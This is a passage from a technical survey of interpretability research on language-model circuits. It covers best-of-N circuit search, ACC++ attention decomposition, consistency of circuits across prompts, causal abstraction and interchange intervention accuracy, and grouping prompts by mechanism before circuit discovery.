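On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model's connections, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. The standard search needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the model, to do as well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges, 0.3% of the model, reached 0.4 on average. Averaging the scores over the ten prompts before building a circuit, as studies of whole datasets do, was no better than using the original prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may weaken edges that matter only for the original wording.

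Picking the best of ten circuits using the same query that supplies the final score inflates the result. But selection alone can't explain a score of 0.6, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. For the astronomy questions, adding random noise to the original prompt's edge scores or randomly replacing some of its edges also produced small faithful circuits, though paraphrases did better. Part of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts.

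The winning circuit shows that a small set of edges can reproduce the model's behaviour on the question. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those edges, since Chen and colleagues had found sets of edges that solve IOI equally well but barely overlap. Wu and Barez also removed the circuit and tested the rest of the model, which scored close to random. The same happened when they removed circuits that scored badly themselves, so the test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

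Overlap between circuits is some evidence of a shared mechanism. For one IOI prompt, seven circuits of 500 edges each (the dataset's, the prompt's own and five from paraphrases) had 66 edges in common. Across prompts, 30% to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the dataset's circuit. However, the "paraphrases" for IOI were nine other prompts from the dataset, so this test still used templated data.

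A further experiment links NDF to the effect of editing a circuit. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun and for which they had a circuit with an NDF above 0.8. They used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and worst of the ten circuits for each prompt, then set those features to zero. The difference between the logits for "he" and "she" shrank by an average of 0.81 with the best circuit's features and 0.23 with the worst's. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large for the best circuits, so their larger effect didn't come only from having more gender features.

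Best-of-N sampling took 132 seconds on average to find and test a circuit for an astronomy question. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, took about five hours for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Like other circuit searches, best-of-N sampling only handles one-token answers. Its circuits consist of unlabelled edges, which people still have to interpret.

### Splitting an attention score into signals

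ACC++ analyzes the attention pattern, which attribution graphs hold fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses it to trace a circuit from one run of the model, without a counterfactual prompt, patching or a trained replacement model.

An attention head compares the residual stream at the current token, the *destination*, with the stream at each earlier token, the *source*. Its score for a pair of tokens $d$ and $s$ is

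$$A'_{ds} = \mathbf{x}_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_s$$

where $\mathbf{x}_d$ and $\mathbf{x}_s$ are the two streams and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. A function called *softmax* turns the scores for all the sources into attention weights that add up to 1.

ACC++ splits this score in two ways at once. *Singular value decomposition*, a standard technique from linear algebra, writes $\Omega$ as a sum of paired directions. Each pair has a direction $\mathbf{u}_k$ for the destination, a direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ for the source and a strength $\sigma_k$. Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 such pairs. The residual stream is itself a sum of the outputs $\mathbf{o}_c$ of all the earlier components $c$. Together, these give

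$$A'_{ds} = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} (\mathbf{o}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}_k)\,\sigma_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_s)$$

Each term comes from what one component writes along one direction, which Franco and colleagues call a *signal*. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used these directions to estimate how much one head changes another's attention score. ACC++ treats every combination of component and direction separately and measures effects on the attention weight after softmax instead of the raw score.

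This second change matters because attention weights depend on the differences between the sources' scores. A signal that raises every source's score equally leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't explain where the head attends. ACC++ ranks the signals by their contribution to the attention weight on the chosen source. It removes the strongest one, recalculates the weight, and continues until the weight falls below a threshold. It uses the removed signals as the explanation.

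For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or 2.5 times an equal share. As a made-up example, suppose a head can attend to five tokens, so the threshold is 0.5. The chosen source has a score of 4 and the others each have a score of 1, which gives the chosen source a weight of 0.83. The strongest signal adds 1.5 to the chosen source's score and nothing to the others. Without that signal, the weight falls to 0.53, still above the threshold. The next signal adds 1.0, and removing it too lowers the weight to 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the explanation consists of these two signals.

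ACC++ repeats this for signals at the source tokens. To build a whole circuit, it starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, explains the attention of each head among them, then moves on to the heads that wrote the signals, and so on back through the model. All the removals are arithmetic on stored values, so the model runs only once.

ACC++ effectively compares each signal with its absence, so it may include signals that would be just as strong on a similar prompt with a different answer. The same happens when researchers score features against zero.

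The circuits are small, averaging 85 components and 154 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 87 components and 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B. The previous version of the method gave 688 components and 7,086 edges for Gemma. Franco and colleagues also checked that the signals affect the model's answers as well as its attention. Removing or strengthening them changed performance on IOI much more than doing the same to random signals.

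### Name order and wording in three models

ACC++ gives every prompt its own circuit, so researchers can check which prompts have similar circuits. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and the two name orders, ABBA and BABA. The wordings range from "Then, B and A went to the PLACE" to sentences about a long argument or a commute. They traced each prompt that the model got right, measured the overlap between the circuits, and grouped similar circuits.

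The three models split the prompts differently. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean groups, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits showed some tendency to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues think Gemma may respond to finer details of the prompts than name order and wording.

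The groups were clearer when the comparison took account of the direction each signal used than when it considered only which components took part. A search that only lists heads would therefore miss much of the variation. These results also depend on a template. Franco and colleagues could attribute the groups to name order or wording only because they had varied each one systematically.

To see what differs between GPT-2's two groups, they picked the most typical circuit in each and compared the signals reaching the same heads. Some heads received almost identical signals. But for head 9.9, one of the Name Mover Heads that copy the answer into the output, the signals at the destination token had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in roughly opposing directions.

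The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes a matching signal at "to". Head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer, "Justin", is the first name, so that signal would pick out the wrong one. Head 9.9 instead relies on broader cues, such as a signal for tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

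Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to identify the answer in the two name orders. The opposing signals at head 9.9 are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the place rule for IOI, the variable that records which name repeats has one value for ABBA and the other for BABA, so this one rule would also send opposite signals to the Name Movers. The clean split between the groups is better evidence because it reflects different combinations of components and directions, which a change of sign alone wouldn't produce. A transfer test between the groups would be stronger still.

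The same analysis on a multilingual model, mGPT, used 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used mostly the same components in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to a language.

### How many signals have a readable meaning?

The descriptions of signals come from ordinary text. For each signal, Franco and colleagues searched a 10,000-document sample of the Pile for the token pairs where it was strongest. A language model read the top 40 passages and wrote a short description. A second language model then judged whether the description fitted each of 40 passages, half from the top of the list and half chosen at random.

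A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its top passages significantly more often than random ones. Of the more than 13,000 signals per model, drawn from 100 IOI prompts, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

This is a low bar, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, because it separates signals from noise without showing that a description is precise. The judge was right about 70% of the passages for the typical GPT-2 signal and 60% for the typical Gemma signal, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier study with a similar procedure reported 76% for sparse autoencoder features. The share of interpretable signals is also lowest in the largest model, which is discouraging for use on bigger models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

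The passages behind a description can be only loosely related to the prompt. For the "second item" signal at head 9.9, the top passages are mostly program code and formulas, such as a "2" after a "1" or a "Y" after an "X". These fit "Kelly" after "Jack" only if the reader accepts that two people in a sentence are like two variables in a program. For the circuits they discuss in detail, Franco and colleagues used a stronger model to write the descriptions and Claude to help reduce the traces to a readable summary.

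ACC++ has other limits. Its threshold is a rule of thumb, and raising it gives smaller circuits. The multilingual study used 1.5 times an equal share instead of 2.5. The method removes signals in a fixed order, so it may not find the smallest possible set. Most importantly, it doesn't trace back through MLPs. If an MLP writes a signal that changes where a head attends, ACC++ identifies the signal but not what made the MLP produce it. Attribution graphs do trace through MLPs, but they don't explain why heads attend where they do.

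A circuit can use the model's own MLP neurons as its units, which avoids training a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. Their scoring method, *RelP*, treats attention weights and other nonlinear steps as constants when calculating gradients, but trains nothing and leaves the model's output unchanged. They also scored neurons against zero instead of a counterfactual prompt, because many real behaviours have no obvious counterfactual, and report that their findings still held. However, they averaged the scores over 300 training examples from a template, so this is not yet evidence about single prompts.

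### Do circuits for single prompts agree?

If a model handles a task in one way, the circuits for different prompts should share most of their parts and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both expectations on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

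For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model with EAP-IG or RelP, using a corrupted version of the prompt for comparison, and kept the top 10%. They did this for *components*, meaning whole attention heads and MLPs, and separately for individual MLP neurons. The task's circuit then consists of the parts that appear in at least a set share $P$ of the single-prompt circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S_P$ is this consensus circuit, their measure of consistency is

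$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. With $P$ at 50%, the consensus is {a, b}. It covers two thirds of the first two circuits and one third of the third, so reuse is 56%. With $P$ at 100%, only a remains and reuse is 33%.

The table shows the results with $P$ at 50%. The last column is the *specificity gap*, or how much further accuracy falls when the researchers disable a task's own circuit than when they disable another task's circuit.

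| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are therefore very consistent, but they reveal little about any particular task. Disabling the circuit for addition hurts another task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which has nothing to do with any task. A consistent circuit may contain parts that the model needs for every task.

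Circuits of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, and almost none do at a threshold of 85%. The reuse of 4% is still far more than chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The few neurons that recur have large effects on their own task, except for IOI, where disabling them left accuracy unchanged.

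Low reuse could mean that the model handles each prompt with different neurons, or that the scores for single prompts are unreliable. *Query Circuits* makes the second explanation plausible, since circuits from single-prompt scores often fail on the prompt they came from. Li and Subramani's comparison of scoring methods also supports it. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

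The consensus rule can also hide a real division within a task. If half of the prompts used one set of neurons and half used another, which GPT-2 small's two groups of IOI circuits suggest is possible, a 75% threshold would discard both sets. Grouping the single-prompt circuits before looking for a consensus, as Franco and colleagues did, would keep both.

Part of the overlap between tasks may come from the counterfactuals, because Li and Subramani made the corrupted prompts for all three multiple-choice tasks by reordering the options. The circuits may therefore reflect how the model matches an answer to its letter, a step the tasks share, more than how it finds the answer. This can't explain all of the overlap, because addition and Boolean logic have no options and their component circuits were hardly more specific.

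Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The features were as specific to each task as neurons were, and only slightly more consistent. Attribution graphs for different prompts may share few features for the same reason, but Li and Subramani didn't test cross-layer transcoders.

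## Does a single causal model survive when the prompts vary?

Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter for one prompt mostly don't matter for other prompts of the same task. The model could still be using the same algorithm each time, because different sets of neurons can carry out the same steps. To find out, researchers need to define exactly when an algorithm describes a network and check that condition on every prompt they want to make a claim about.

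### The abstraction condition

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the condition as one equation:

$$\tau\big(M_i(b)\big) = M^*_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $M^*$ is the high-level causal model, $b$ is a prompt, and $i$ is an intervention that sets some of the network's internal variables. $M_i(b)$ stands for all the values in the network when it processes $b$ under that intervention. Three maps translate between the two levels:

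- $\delta$ turns the prompt into values of the algorithm's input variables.
- $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
- $\tau$ turns the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables.

On the left, we run the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the prompt and the intervention, then run the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network exactly if both sides agree for every prompt and every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

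In the running IOI example, $b$ is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and $\delta(b)$ is (Mary, John, John). The intervention $i$ replaces the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the names Mary, John, Mary. Then $\omega(i)$ sets $P$, the variable indicating which of the first two names repeats, to 1. The algorithm outputs "John", and GPT-2 small typically does too. IIA relaxes the condition by comparing only the outputs and counting how often they match.

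Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat a general form of this equation as the rule behind many definitions of abstraction, and describe interchange interventions as a weaker kind. An interchange intervention can only set a variable to a value that some prompt produces, so the choice of prompts determines both where researchers test the algorithm and which interventions they can use. With 1,000 prompts, there are 999,000 ways to pair a base with a different source. One more prompt adds 2,000 swaps, any of which could fail.

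### Where the input map comes from

Earlier definitions of abstraction had no separate input map. With a template, $\delta$ is easy to overlook because the researcher picks the names and puts them in the slots, and so knows $\delta(b)$ before the prompt exists. A schema for model-generated prompts provides much of the same information, since it records which span of a sentence contains which name.

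Passages from existing text have no slots. Here are two invented examples:

- "Mary rang John at noon, and an hour later he posted a parcel to"
- "Mary told John about Ann, so John wrote to"

The algorithm needs three names, but the passage about the parcel has "he" instead of a third. A reader would fill in John, while a program that collects names would leave the variable empty, making $\delta$ *partial*, or undefined for some prompts. In the passage about Ann, $\delta$ is ambiguous. It could give (Mary, John, John), which makes the algorithm output Mary, or (John, Ann, John), which makes it output Ann. The clusters of unlabelled text that Marks and colleagues collected have no $\delta$ until somebody proposes variables.

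In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues allow $\tau$ and $\omega$ to be partial too. If the network reaches a state that $\tau$ can't translate, they count the equation as false, though they also mention mapping all such states to a special "undefined" value. Under the strict rule, a single passage that produces such a state breaks an exact abstraction over a whole corpus.

Mistakes in $\delta$ also lead to wrong labels for the network's internal states. Geiger and colleagues show that for interchange interventions, a researcher only has to specify the input map and which parts of the network correspond to which variable. The meaning of each internal state then follows from the prompt that produced it. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads' output on a prompt stands for the value of $P$ on that prompt. If $\delta$ assigns the wrong name to "he", that output gets the wrong label, and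 interchange interventions that use it will fail even if the network follows the algorithm exactly. The construction also fails if two prompts produce the same internal state but have different values of $P$.

A single prompt has a valid $\delta$, but its only possible source is itself, so the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA then measures only whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. On the running example, "remove the repeated name", "output the first name" and "always output Mary" would all score 100%.

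### What a partial fit does to the score

Suppose that an algorithm describes the network perfectly on a share $p$ of the prompts, and that the network does something else on the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A swap involves two prompts, and it only works reliably if the algorithm describes both of them. If we pair prompts at random, this is true of a share $p^2$ of the pairs. On the other pairs, suppose that the two outputs agree by chance with probability $c$. The expected score is then

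$$\text{IIA} = p^2 + (1-p^2)\,c$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $c = 0.1$, this gives an IIA of $0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.1 = 0.541$, even though the algorithm is exactly right for 70% of the prompts. Conversely, an IIA of 0.70 would mean that the algorithm describes about 82% of the prompts.

The researcher can raise the score by dropping prompts that the algorithm doesn't describe. Starting with 1,000 prompts, 700 of which fit, the options look like this:

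| Prompts kept | Share that fits the algorithm | Expected IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.541 |
| 900 | 78% | 0.644 |
| 800 | 88% | 0.789 |
| 700 | 100% | 1.000 |

In the last row, the algorithm makes no mistakes, but the claim no longer covers 300 of the prompts. A paper that reported the IIA of 1 without explaining how the researcher chose the 700 would mislead readers.

A score of 0.541 could also arise if every swap had the same 46% chance of failing, whichever prompts it used. In that case there would be no well-behaved 700 to find. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticizes IIA for not showing how the failures are spread over the inputs. It proposes looking at individual pairs of inputs to find groups on which the abstraction is fully faithful, then extending the grouping to inputs outside the sample.

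That extension matters because a researcher who selects prompts by whether their swaps succeed will find some successful group by luck. The group is more convincing if it follows a rule about the prompts themselves, such as "exactly one name repeats", and if swaps also succeed on new prompts that satisfy the rule.

### Combining several causal models

Early studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since a single failed swap rules out a whole set. They also think a score such as 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading. They instead use several causal models and assign each input to one of them.

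They tested this on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. There are 1,000 possible inputs, all of the form "X+Y+Z=". A person might add X and Y first, or Y and Z, and the network might do either, both or neither. Each candidate causal model has one intermediate variable, which holds one number, the sum of two numbers, or the whole sum. The candidates make different predictions about swaps. For the base 4+2+8 (which equals 14) and the source 3+9+7 (which equals 19), three of them predict:

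| Variable that the layer holds | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 19 |

To find where each variable might be stored, they used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates has the effect the causal model predicts. They searched each of the 12 layers, with up to 256 coordinates. Since each rotation is trained to match the causal model being tested, a low score is fairly good evidence against that model, at least for a variable stored in this way.

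Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the whole sum was left. In between, no causal model of the intermediate steps fitted well. The models with X + Y or with Z alone fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can add X to Y before it reaches Z.

The causal model with the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial. It assumes only that the layer contains enough information to determine the answer, and does not specify how the network computes it. Any network that solves the task could pass this test, given enough coordinates to swap.

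Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two numbers for each combination. *Faithfulness* is the combination's IIA, and *strength* is the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial causal model. In their illustration, one model covers inputs with X up to 3, another covers X from 4 to 6, and the trivial model covers the rest. The strength is 60%, because the two non-trivial models cover six of the ten values of X.

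In the experiment, a search procedure chose the groups:

1. For each candidate model, score every pair of inputs: 1 if the swaps in both directions match the model's predictions, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. For each candidate, build a group by adding inputs, starting with those that have the most successful pairings, as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold.
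3. Let the candidate with the largest group keep its inputs, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
4. Give whatever is left to the trivial model.

At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than any of their members alone when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

They reported more exact figures for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical formulas like "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 possible formulas. At layer 10, with a threshold of 1, the single causal models in one comparison each covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, while its members alone each covered less than 50%.

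At a threshold of 0.8, every causal model, combined or not, covered all 64 formulas, so an IIA of 0.8 couldn't distinguish between rival accounts on this task. The answer is always true or false, so an algorithm can agree by chance. If chance agreement is about 50%, an algorithm that describes none of the inputs would score about 0.5, and one that describes 77% of them would score 0.8.

Combined causal models are still useful because each group has a definite algorithm that predicts the results of swaps, and the strength score shows how much of the task the explanation covers. A combined model also fits the gradual change between layers better than a single algorithm does. But the data don't establish Pîslar and colleagues' conclusion that the network switches between algorithms depending on the input. A layer might hold an unfinished mixture of X + Y and Z on every input, so that some swaps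 happen to produce the right answer and others don't.

The search also scores each group only on swaps between its own members. If one group has 70% of the inputs and another has 30%, the score leaves out the 42% of pairs that have one input from each group. Those pairs would be a good test of whether the groups differ. The search also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule like "X is at most 3". A list is enough when there are only 1,000 inputs and a researcher can try them all, but ordinary text always contains new ones.

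### What happens when one circuit covers two mechanisms

Pîslar and colleagues need candidate algorithms and a $\delta$ for every input to group inputs. Rai and colleagues need neither, because they group prompts by the circuit each one uses. They were concerned that an ordinary circuit search returns a single circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism.

To see what such a search does when the prompts clearly don't share one, they deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". The other was *entity binding*, where the prompt says which object is in each box and the model has to name what is in one of them. For example, a prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", where the answer is "medicine". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges each time. The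 table shows each circuit's faithfulness on held-out prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the scores of 0.92 and 0.70 would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. The mixture is visible in the circuit's edges, of which 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

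This can happen even when the tasks aren't equally common. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of words. A circuit found using only the sequence prompts scored below zero on IOI. Once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit.

Sometimes the search finds a circuit for only one of the tasks instead of merging them. When they repeated the test with addition and entity binding using EAP, a cruder way of estimating the scores, the mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. This could be worse than a merged circuit, since it leaves out half of the prompts, but it is easier to notice if the researcher scores each kind of prompt separately. They did find merging in seven of the nine mixtures they tested with EAP, and they describe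 it as a possibility that faithfulness doesn't reveal, not something that always happens.

### Variants of the same task

Mixing addition with boxes is an extreme case. To test more realistic variation, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave the 136 pairs in their transfer tests, across three models. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points.

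| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. On sequences, every pair transferred both ways.

The middle column contains very different cases. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the last box, where the dedicated circuit reached 0.93. The last-box circuit transferred well to questions about the first box. Two other pairs also count as one-way, although no circuit in them fell short by more than about 0.03, so they are hardly evidence of a second mechanism.

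The test may also be too generous, because it only penalises circuits for scoring too low. A circuit that Qwen uses for lists of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on lists of two. By Rai and colleagues' rule, this circuit transfers, but it greatly exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer.

The seven pairs that fail both ways are the strongest evidence that one task can involve more than one mechanism. Three of them, one for each model, compare ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels reached 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Despite these losses, each circuit still recovers more than half of the behaviour on the other variant, so the two probably share some steps.

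This result complicates the case for a single causal model. The rule "output the name that doesn't repeat" applies equally well to Mary and John and to X and Y, and $\delta$ is obvious for both. A person would see one algorithm, but the network seems to have two partly different circuits. The rule could still describe both correctly if they compute the same $P$. Only interchange interventions between the two kinds of prompt could show this, and Rai and colleagues compared circuits without proposing a causal model.

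### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by mechanism and then running an ordinary circuit search on each group, a method they call *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*.

The version they tested scores every edge separately for each prompt and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses the result to 20 numbers per prompt and groups the prompts with k-means clustering, without using their task or variant labels. As a control, they also divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes.

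On mixtures of different tasks, the clustering produced seven clusters each for GPT-2 small and Qwen and eleven for Llama, and each cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequence prompts but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the reverse was true for circuits from the IOI clusters. The random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits were about equally faithful on all prompts.

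Within one task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that fail to transfer both ways, the clustering put 100% of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts in clusters dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the clustering looks for differences in the prompts' edge scores, so the more important test is whether the resulting circuits behave differently. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. The random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven.

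For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. This is expected for the 43 pairs that transfer both ways, if the two variants share a mechanism. It is harder to interpret for the 86 pairs that transfer only one way, because either there is no boundary or the method isn't sensitive enough to find it.

The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within each task. A standard statistical rule chose a median of ten clusters for sets with only two or three variants, so they matched the number to the variants they had written. That isn't possible with ordinary text, because nobody knows how many mechanisms a collection of passages involves. The edge scores also required a counterfactual of the same length for every prompt, and mined passages don't come with one.

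Grouping the prompts first is still clearly better than averaging over all of them. It can reveal a division that a researcher hadn't thought of, and it works with existing search methods. It also offers a practical way to apply Wu and colleagues' proposal to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under that definition each task always has a single circuit, but the hard part becomes deciding which prompts belong to the task. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to a cluster and what to do with clusters that nobody can describe. A cluster without a description has no $\delta$, so it can have a circuit but not a causal model.

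### Explaining one prompt at a time

Some researchers would rather explain individual prompts than build a causal model of the whole task. The results from Franco and colleagues make this approach attractive, since the same IOI prompts fell into different groups in each of three language models, and Gemma's groups followed neither name order nor wording closely. If the boundaries between groups depend on details that nobody has identified, any general causal model will have exceptions that its builders can't predict. Someone who wants to know why a language model gave one particular answer may not need a general causal model.

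But an explanation of one prompt is hard to refute, because without a second prompt IIA can't distinguish it from other explanations that give the same answer. Even the set of edges involved may not be unique, since Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits that barely overlap.

In practice, good explanations of single prompts use a second prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got their best evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "Texas" as an intermediate step to "Austin" by taking "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and activating them in the prompt about Dallas. This is close to an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, with Dallas as the base and Oakland as the source. The two prompts make up a very small template, which the researchers wrote after they had seen the mechanism.

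Single-prompt circuits can also differ without implementing different algorithms. Franco and colleagues compared the signals in typical circuits for the two IOI name orders and found similar signals at different heads. For example, the signals at the destination token for head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matched those for head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. They suggest that different heads can route similar information in different templates. A combined causal model could describe this by applying the same rule to both templates, with its variable in a different place for each.

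*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) provides evidence that prompts can share a step even when their wording differs much more. For tasks such as naming a country's capital or giving an antonym, it compares prompts that describe the task with prompts that only give examples. It identifies the important attention heads for each task separately in the two styles. Some heads are important in both styles and produce the same outputs in both. Unrelated tasks, such as translation, often use a different set of heads.

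This suggests that a causal model may survive in part. A variable for the prompt's task could apply to both instructions and examples, even if the steps that set it differ. A researcher could then claim that the later part of the algorithm holds for all the prompts and limit the claim about the earlier steps to one style. Explaining each prompt separately would miss the shared step, which only shows up when someone compares prompts.

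### Keeping the template as a controlled experiment

Much of the evidence against relying on one template comes from experiments that use templates. Rai and colleagues could tell that changing names to letters breaks IOI circuits, and that asking for a sum in words doesn't break the circuit for "10 + 50 =", because they changed one thing at a time. They also built every counterfactual by a fixed rule, which for entity binding was to ask about a box that wasn't in the list. Two collections of web text would have differed in length, topic, vocabulary and difficulty at once, so a circuit's failure to transfer between them would have had many possible explanations.

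A template also makes a claim easier to check. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that papers are hard to compare because words like "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities and different kinds of intervention. A templated study with a causal model has to specify the inputs, variables and swaps, so another researcher can repeat the swaps and find out whether the claim is true, though the claim may be narrow.

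A researcher can treat a narrow sentence frame as a starting point. They can establish the causal model where $\delta$ is certain, then change the frame one property at a time and run swaps between old and new prompts. If the swaps succeed, the domain of $\delta$ grows. If they fail, the researcher has found a boundary and knows which property caused it. This weakens the usual objection that a claim about how a model completes 15 sentence frames about gifts is too narrow to be interesting.

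This approach can only find boundaries along the properties that someone thinks to vary, whereas clustering might find others. It also becomes slow as the number of properties grows. Four properties with three values each give 81 kinds of prompt, and testing swaps between every pair would take 3,240 comparisons, each with many prompts.

Even a small controlled change to the prompts can make the comparison unreliable. When Rai and colleagues replaced "box D" with "purple box" in Qwen's prompts, the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. Resampling the test prompts alone could move the score by about 122 percentage points, so they left this pair out of their results.
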